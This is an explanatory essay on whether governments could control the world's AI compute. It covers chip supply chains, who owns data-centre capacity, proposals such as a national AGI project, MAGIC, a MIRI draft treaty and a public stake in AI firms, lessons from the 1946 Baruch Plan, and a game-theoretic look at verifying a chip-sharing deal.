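# Government control of the world's AI compute: why it is hard to achieve and how it could concentrate power

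## What would government control of the world's AI compute be?

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Government control of it would mean that one state, or several together, had the power to decide who may hold or use that capacity. The capacity comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

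People have proposed government control of AI compute for very different reasons. Some want nobody to build AI systems that outperform humans at everything, at least for now. Others want the United States to build them before China does. In 2026 a US senator proposed public ownership of half the largest AI companies, mainly so that ordinary citizens would share in the profits and have a say in the decisions. Compute appeals to people with such different aims because it consists of physical objects that very few companies can make.

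### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Most of these companies send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for manufacture. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

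The most expensive component of a finished chip is high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC joins this memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and over 90% of the main type of packaging capacity, in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That left little for a newcomer to buy, even one with a good design and plenty of money. The packaged chips then go into devices, the devices into servers and the servers into data centre racks, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes in *How AI Chips Are Made*.

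One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and the biggest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, contained hardware worth $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as about 250,000 households. Many companies that train AI models don't own such a site and instead rent capacity over the internet from cloud companies.

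Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses each chip's computing power as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power that vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth stayed steady, the chips sold in any twelve months would make up about 60% of all the capacity sold up to that point (one minus 1/2.5). A government that took control of only new chips could therefore hold most of the world's AI compute within about a year. It would need to control TSMC and a few other suppliers, but not existing data centers. This estimate is optimistic for the government because it assumes that production would keep growing at the same rate after the takeover.

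### Why compute is easier to govern than the rest of AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference on this subject. It says an AI system has three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute), along with the people who put them together. It argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties.

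Large AI clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and storage, so its owner needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building that satellites can photograph. Sastry and colleagues caution that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so an observer who finds the building still does not know whether it runs AI, let alone which model.

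Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if only by unplugging it. A chip running one person's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.

Compute can be quantified, whereas nobody has a similar way to measure a research team's talent. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs and how much memory it has. Legislators can therefore set a numerical limit in law and expect engineers to agree on whether a given machine exceeds it.

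The remaining property is the concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Epoch AI's newer data, which also cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, put Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity at about two-thirds at the end of 2025. But TSMC makes chips for all three companies, so competition among designers has not made manufacturing less concentrated. The exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. It developed a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

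Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but they rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, which limits what control of compute can achieve. Training a leading model or serving it to millions of people takes a vast number of chips, but a single copy runs on perhaps a few dozen, and a thief can steal it as a file. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI cannot prevent the worst harms alone, and that governments also need some control over development, before there is a model to copy.

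### Who owns it now

Governments used to own most of the large machines. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. It had 27,648 chips, cost about $200 million in today's money and served scientists in many fields. Pilz and colleagues studied some 500 systems and found that the private share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. (Some systems have both kinds of owner.) The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and it probably understates the shift, because governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do.

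States kept their machines, but companies built new ones faster after it became clear from models such as GPT-3 that there was money in it. The performance of the leading private systems grew 2.7 times a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9 times, which over six years widens the ratio between them about eightfold. A government that wanted control today would therefore have to take over, regulate or outbid private owners.

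A government would have few owners to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), known in the industry as hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

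Counting compute by location gives slightly different figures. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15%, using older and less complete data. The exact percentages are uncertain, but all these estimates give the United States by far the largest share.

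Governments own very little of this compute. The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to companies based in China and does not measure government ownership. Nvidia markets "sovereign AI" to governments that want national computing capacity, and such projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes, however, that companies appear to own most of these projects.

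The owners of compute are often not the people who train the most capable models on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
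| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

A government with authority over a few cloud companies could cut off OpenAI or Anthropic without acting directly against either. Control of all AI compute would also reach far beyond frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. The medians add up to about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world total. The rest ranks advertisements and social media posts, adds features to search engines, or serves the clouds' many smaller customers. Sastry and colleagues recommend that any scheme exempt small-scale computing for this sort of reason.

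### How much control, and in whose hands

Control comes in degrees, and the mildest measure, reporting, is not really control. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the usual 16-bit precision. These provisions let the government know about the models and clusters but not forbid them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

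Licensing gives the state the power to block sales or uses of compute. It already exists in the form of export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the terms several times. Several authors have suggested a domestic equivalent, under which a company would need a licence to use a very large amount of compute. Critics reply that the biggest companies would get such a licence most easily and might end up writing the rules.

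Allocation goes further, because the state decides who gets compute as well as who does not. Sastry and colleagues discuss how a government might use this power to favour beneficial or defensive research, spread capacity more evenly between countries, speed up or slow down AI progress as a whole, or pool resources with other governments in a joint project. Small versions already exist in the American and British national AI research resources, which give academics access to machines they could not afford. These schemes add some public capacity to a private market, which is different in kind from a state allocating the whole supply.

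Equity stakes come next, though they are harder to rank by how much control they give. A shareholder receives dividends and perhaps votes, but a government that owns a tenth of a chip company may have less say over where the chips go than a government that owns no shares but licenses exports. A stake gives a government control of the company only if it is large enough and carries enough votes. Under full ownership, the state owns the chips or the companies that hold them, and private users must rent access from it.

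Control could rest with a single state, a coalition or a world body. Only the United States could realistically come close to control on its own, since its companies own most of the world's compute and most of the chips are on its soil. It would still depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would cover nearly every choke point in the supply chain, but not Huawei's production. A world body would need China as well. This would be the most politically demanding arrangement, and it resembles the American plan of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority.

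Government control of compute is also distinct from a centralised project, which is a single organisation that alone may develop the most capable models in a country, a coalition or the world. People often discuss the two together, and a government could have both, but either can exist without the other. A government could persuade or pay the leading laboratories to merge into one project while everyone else keeps their chips. It could also ration compute among a dozen competing companies, or deny all of them enough for a large training run and have no project at all.

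### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected the US government to take charge of the effort to build superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, and called the result "the Project". This was more a forecast than a wish, though he thought the alternatives were worse. He argued that a start-up could not keep its models from Chinese spies, and that a technology that might decide wars belonged under a military chain of command, subject to democratic control. He did not insist on nationalisation, and imagined something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of government, laboratories and cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and an enormous computing cluster would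 be built quickly. Control of compute is a means to an end in this account, because the Project would require having the largest cluster in the world and keeping China from having one.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea a formal recommendation in its November 2024 annual report. Citing competition with China, it urged Congress to establish and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The programme would offer multi-year contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give a "DX" rating to items that the AI industry needs. These terms are milder than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. A DX rating is the highest priority in the American system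 for defence orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. Applied to AI chips, the rating would give the government power over how they are allocated, but the recommendation does not forbid private companies to train whatever they like with the chips that remain.

Such a prohibition is central to the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a certain amount of computing power. It would work in a single secure facility, and a global moratorium would make such training illegal for everyone else. Its member states would have to monitor and control the hardware to enforce the moratorium. Miotti and Akash Wasil argued for MAGIC again in *Taking control* (2023),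 on the grounds that companies racing one another cannot be careful with a technology that might cause human extinction, and that a common institution would put the decisions under democratic oversight. MAGIC needs both a centralised project and worldwide control of compute, because without the moratorium it would be one more competitor in the race.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, does not want such a project. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while letting people keep using existing AI. The treaty would set one ceiling, in FLOP, on training and another on post-training, the further training of existing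 models. An international authority would monitor training runs below these ceilings but above a lower threshold.

The draft also regulates hardware very strictly. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, meaning more than 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $540,000 at the launch price. They make up roughly one millionth of the world's AI compute, and the reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order was some 6,000 times higher. A well-funded university department could own a covered cluster. Such a low threshold makes sense if the worry is that many small clusters could add up to a big one, but the authority would have to know about a very large number of sites.

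Proposals for public ownership come instead from arguments about wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Every AI company with $200 million or more in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). The shares would go into a fund run by an independent commission of seven members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The fund would pay an annual dividend of 5%, which would give every American more than $1,000. Sanders argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge and creative work of tens of millions of people, so the public should share the proceeds and be able to slow the technology down (Common Dreams, *Sanders Introduces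 Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*).

The bill's main terms cover companies and do not mention chips, but it might give more control over compute than its supporters advertise. Sanders puts the value of the fund at nearly $7 trillion. If that is half the companies' stock, they are worth about $14 trillion in total, more than fourteen times investors' valuation of Anthropic at the time. He must therefore be counting the big technology companies, which own most of the world's compute. The commission would also vote its shares, with instructions to block decisions that hurt the American people. Half the stock is just short of a majority, and much would depend on its voting rights, but it is hard to see who could outvote the commission for long. Its seven members would then have great influence over something like 70% of the world's AI compute.

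According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, the bill has virtually no chance of passing, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, an example Sanders likes, may hold at most 10% of any one company. Smaller stakes have some unexpected supporters. President Trump has mused about a government share in AI companies as a kind of partnership with the public, and his administration has already taken stakes in semiconductor and quantum computing firms. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 and has reportedly offered a 5% stake, a tenth of what Sanders asks for. A stake of that size would earn the public some money if the company did well, but it would not let a government decide who may use any of the company's chips.

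### Two objections

Critics make two complaints about government control of the world's compute, often together, but each requires different evidence.

One objection is that government control of AI compute is intractable, meaning that governments could not establish it or could not keep it. States and companies might refuse to hand over something so valuable. Owners might hide chips or smuggle them, as hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents seem to have reached China despite American export controls. Better algorithms might let people train dangerous models with so little hardware that controlling the large clusters would no longer matter. Someone could accept all of these claims about politics and engineering and still think that government control would be good if it were possible.

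The other objection is about power concentration, a shift of power to so few people that others can no longer check or remove them. If advanced AI comes to do much of the world's work, including the work of soldiers and officials, whoever decides who may use compute will have power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour compute governance, list this among its risks. The objection grows stronger the more completely a government or world body controls compute, and better detection of hidden chips would not answer it.

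Government control of compute could fail as a worldwide safeguard and still concentrate power in one government, although a scheme that failed completely would give nobody any power. Suppose the United States took charge of the compute on its own soil but could not stop China or a network of smugglers from building more elsewhere. The race that control was supposed to end would continue, but one government would decide who may use about 70% of the world's AI compute.

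## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and the only plants that could produce the explosive for them, while other governments worked to catch up. It made an official and fairly detailed offer to hand both over to an international authority. People who want a treaty on AI still look back to that offer. Guerreschi, for instance, runs a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI and hopes to succeed where the original plan failed.

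### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee brought in five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Three others were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The fifth was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He drafted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

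In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously abandoned their starting point, the obvious scheme in which nations would promise not to build bombs and foreign inspectors would check. To produce either nuclear electricity or a bomb, a country mines uranium, then enriches it (raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) or uses it in a reactor that yields plutonium. Inspectors at a lawful plant would therefore have to establish what its owners intended, and the group doubted that anyone could do this reliably.

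The consultants also had practical worries about inspection. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the meters, and keep track of the country's scientists and probably its students. Good engineers would not want such a job, and the consultants feared it would attract the sort of men who had once enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research might not recognise a new kind of plant. A nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat too.

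They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate all the world's enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. (Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but someone with enough uranium can use it to turn thorium into bomb material.) Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever the owner intends, and other nations can respond before a bomb exists.

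The consultants would have let nations and companies use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate power from "denatured" fuel, to which the Authority had added another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. They estimated that the Authority's own plants would still produce about half of the world's atomic power. They wanted to keep its monopoly small because centralised authority might otherwise "make the price of security seem too high". They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as congressional committees examine American agencies. They left the details to the negotiators, so the plan left most of the problem of concentrated power unsolved.

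The Authority also could not defend its plants against the country that hosted them. The consultants proposed to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would know that its rivals had similar ones on theirs. The reliance on denaturing was a weaker point. Twelve days after the plan was published, a State Department press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had called together its leading scientists to examine how much safety denaturing offered. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, calls the reliance on denaturing misguided. Without denaturing, ordinary power reactors would presumably have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would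 have had to own nearly the whole industry.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but was vaguer about who would own the mines. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret his proposal as leaving mining and refining to private industry.

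Baruch's most conspicuous addition was punishment. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences that ranged from owning a bomb to obstructing the Authority, and he wanted no member of the Security Council to be able to protect a violator with its veto. He wanted to act quickly because he reckoned that a nation that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months. But Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he could no longer give up his demand in negotiations. The Soviet Union, usually outvoted at the United Nations, saw the veto as its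 main protection there, so Baruch's demand put much of the talks at risk for something that would have gained the United States very little.

The order of the steps mattered more. In Baruch's version, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system of control was working, but a survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's, would come at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away halfway through, having learnt a good deal and given up little. Barnard and colleagues had already put control of raw materials first. They had not required the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, and they had reassured American readers that the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed midway. The Soviet Union would probably not have accepted their version either.

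Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. Every nation would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months of the treaty's entry into force. In practice this applied only to the United States, which would have lost its bombs before anyone inspected the Soviet Union. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would deal with compliance.

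When the commission voted at the end of December 1946, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because an international monopoly without the Soviet Union would have been pointless. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, as the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

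### Why the talks failed

The most familiar explanation is mistrust, which was already high before Baruch presented the plan. In February and March 1946, newspapers reported on Soviet atomic spies in North America, Soviet troops overstayed a deadline to leave Iran, and the diplomat George Kennan advised Washington in his "Long Telegram" that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

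Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their missiles in the 1970s, when they still distrusted each other. By then both had large arsenals, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite without asking permission. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and it could not see what was happening inside the Soviet Union without sending people there.

The Authority's geologists would have needed the right to enter any region of the Soviet Union, which hardly let foreigners travel. Stalin had a military reason to object, beyond any paranoia. In January 1946 American war planners had listed 17 Soviet cities to attack with atomic bombs, and a survey of mines and factories would have helped them add targets. While the Soviet Union had no bomb, secrecy about its territory was one of its better defences. Each side's plan therefore required the other to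 begin by giving up a major military asset. The Soviet Union would also have taken the greater risk, because American scientists would still have known how to rebuild their country's bombs, while the locations revealed by a survey could not have been made secret again.

The American monopoly on the bomb made concessions look unnecessary to officials in Washington. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leading administrators of wartime science, had expected the lead to last only three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and they were nearly right. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay dominant for decades. In polls of September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of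 the bomb, though 90% thought other countries would soon build one.

The same monopoly gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviet government hoped to have its own bomb in a few years, so it had little to gain from a plan that would stop its programme before the American one.

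Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure to have had more than enough causes. They also caution that this is only one case, and that a single large shock might have changed the outcome. The monopoly seems to be the most important cause, because it lay behind the disputes about sequence and inspection. If so, the best time for an agreement was before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, but Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

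### The monopoly at home

Meanwhile, Congress put atomic energy inside the United States under civilian control. It passed over a bill that the military favoured and adopted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed in August. The Act gave a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the country's fissile material (the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and almost all the plants that made it. Lilienthal, who had wanted an international agency to hold a similar monopoly worldwide, became the Commission's first chairman.

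The monopoly kept bomb material out of private hands and gave civilians formal charge of it. It also produced a huge arsenal. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of nuclear bombs, most of them American, rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959. The monopoly did not keep the bomb from other countries that were determined to have it. Britain tested one in 1952, even though the Act had cut off most of its wartime nuclear cooperation with the United States.

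The government later gave up part of the monopoly voluntarily. A 1954 law let companies own reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel from the state. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let them own the fuel too. This is some evidence that state control of compute need not be permanent. But the change took 18 years, and the government gave up only the part that industry wanted. It kept the weapons, the power to license and, for another three decades, the enrichment plants.

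Secrecy weakened the checks on those in charge more than ownership did. Groves won arguments during and after the war by pointing out that his opponents did not know what he knew. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard when they disputed his estimate of the Soviet programme, and kept Congress from properly questioning his policies. Secrecy even misled the military planners who chose the 17 Soviet cities. They assumed that they would need 196 bombs, when the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

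The 1946 Act turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. Information about making bombs or fissile material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission released it. Oppenheimer chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee, which advised in October 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The advice was secret, and outsiders could take little part in the debate before Truman approved the programme three months later.

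In 1954 the commission held a security hearing on Oppenheimer. The charges cited his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His lawyer lacked clearance to see some of the evidence. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one to recommend that he lose his access to secrets, and the commissioners agreed, four to one. The US Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

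The Atomic Energy Commission sidelined Oppenheimer as a critic without imprisoning him, by taking away his security clearance. He could no longer read the documents on which policy depended, or discuss them with the people who could. The fear of spies had a real basis, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. But secrecy was more effective at keeping the size of the arsenal from American war planners than at keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union. A state that owned most AI compute and classified what ran on it would have the same power to decide who knew enough to criticize its policy.

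### What replaced the plan

President Eisenhower took a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes a bargain in which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology and other countries would forgo nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries now have reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspection.

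The agency's inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with a country's own accounts. Apart from a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, the IAEA controls none of the supply. It cannot forbid a member to enrich uranium. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto still applies, but it cannot punish anyone itself. A country may also leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

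This is very close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had dismissed, in which nations run the dangerous plants and inspectors check what the plants are used for. It has worked better than they expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American and Soviet protection also helped, by giving many allies less reason to want a bomb. Inspectors also missed a good deal. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites.

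The treaty did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union built up tens of thousands of warheads as members. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers a similar regime a possible foundation for governing AI, but finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A similar treaty for AI chips might keep them from smaller countries while the United States and China kept racing.

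### How far AI chips resemble uranium

Groves claimed in December 1945 that the trust through which the United States and its allies bought ore controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The Soviet Union nevertheless found enough uranium in Central Asia and in the parts of Germany and Czechoslovakia under its influence. Holding a large share of current output gives little control if a determined rival can open new mines. Chips are a much better choke point in this respect, because the lithography machines needed to make them can't be mined like uranium, and Huawei's separate supply chain is still small.

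Private companies, however, now hold the AI compute. In 1946 the American government already owned the bombs, the plants and most of the relevant secrets, so it could offer them to an international body without expropriating anyone. A government today would have to buy out, compel or persuade the big cloud companies before it had anything comparable to offer.

They would also have much more to lose. In 1946 uranium had only minor commercial uses and the first nuclear power station was years away, so Barnard and colleagues could promise nations a share in an industry that did not yet exist. AI chips already earn their owners a great deal of money. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials. Those techniques and materials gave Barnard and colleagues physical grounds for separating dangerous activities from safe ones,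 but the same AI chip can be used to train a dangerous model one week and rank advertisements the next.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a hidden stockpile keeps its value indefinitely. Hidden chips would matter less as the world's supply grew. If the world's AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, a stockpile of chips that makes up 10% of the total today will make up 4% in a year and under 2% in two. A controlling body could therefore tolerate some chips escaping its control early on. But the old chips would still perform as many operations as before, and better algorithms could make those operations more dangerous. The consultants of 1946 hoped for rules that would stay valid for a decade or two, while a limit set in FLOP would probably need revision much sooner.

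Banned AI work is harder to detect than banned nuclear work. The largest AI clusters, like the enrichment plants of the 1940s, are hard to hide because they are enormous and use a great deal of power. But a uranium enrichment plant has only a few uses, whereas a data centre may be doing something harmless. A nuclear test also produces shock waves and fallout that other countries can detect, and a training run leaves no such trace.

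The 1946 argument for ownership also applies to AI compute. If only an international body could run large clusters, any other large cluster would be a violation, whatever it was computing. The Multinational AGI Consortium would follow much the same principle. Such a body would start from a worse position than the Atomic Development Authority would have, because millions of chips are already in use. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a separate appendix on how to find them.

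Zaidi and Dafoe point to other differences that make AI harder to bring under international control than atomic energy. Everyone in 1946 knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the accident risks of AI can sound theoretical or fantastic. Extra bombs also lose much of their strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, but better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful.

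However, no country would have to give up a finished weapon that it alone possesses. The United States and China both have advanced AI, and neither has the superintelligence that the strictest proposals would forbid. Their situation is closer to the one in which Bohr wanted to negotiate than to the one in which Baruch did. But the United States has far more AI compute than China, and a treaty that froze that lead might look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow.

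## Would states and companies give up their AI compute?

Under an agreement on AI compute, each party would have to give up an advantage before it could be sure that the others had done the same, a problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The agreement would also need more parties than that plan did. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which together hold most of the chips and the means of making them, would have to join, as would China, which would have to stop expanding its own supply chain. In most of these countries, companies own the chips and factories, and their shareholders would expect payment.

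### Why each state may refuse a deal that all of them want

Suppose two states, A and B, each own a large stock of AI chips and have promised to hand it to a joint authority. Each can hand over its chips or secretly keep them. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B hands over its chips | B keeps its chips |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over its chips** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A keeps its chips** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

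The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer the deal (3 each) to an open race (1 each). But if B hands over its chips, A gets 4 by keeping its own and only 3 by handing them over. If B keeps its chips, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by handing them over. A therefore does better by keeping its chips whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they race.

Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the honest state to take back its chips and resume the race, which gives each state 1 point. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth an average of 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, points. That is less than the 3 points for complying whenever p is more than one third, so inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss more than half of it.

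A state must also worry that the other will cheat anyway. Let q be the probability A assigns to B complying. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, handing over the chips is worth 3q + 0.5(1 − q) to A, and keeping them is worth 2.5q + (1 − q), so handing over is better only if q is above 50%. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, q only has to be above 12.5%, so good inspection can greatly reduce how much A needs to trust B.

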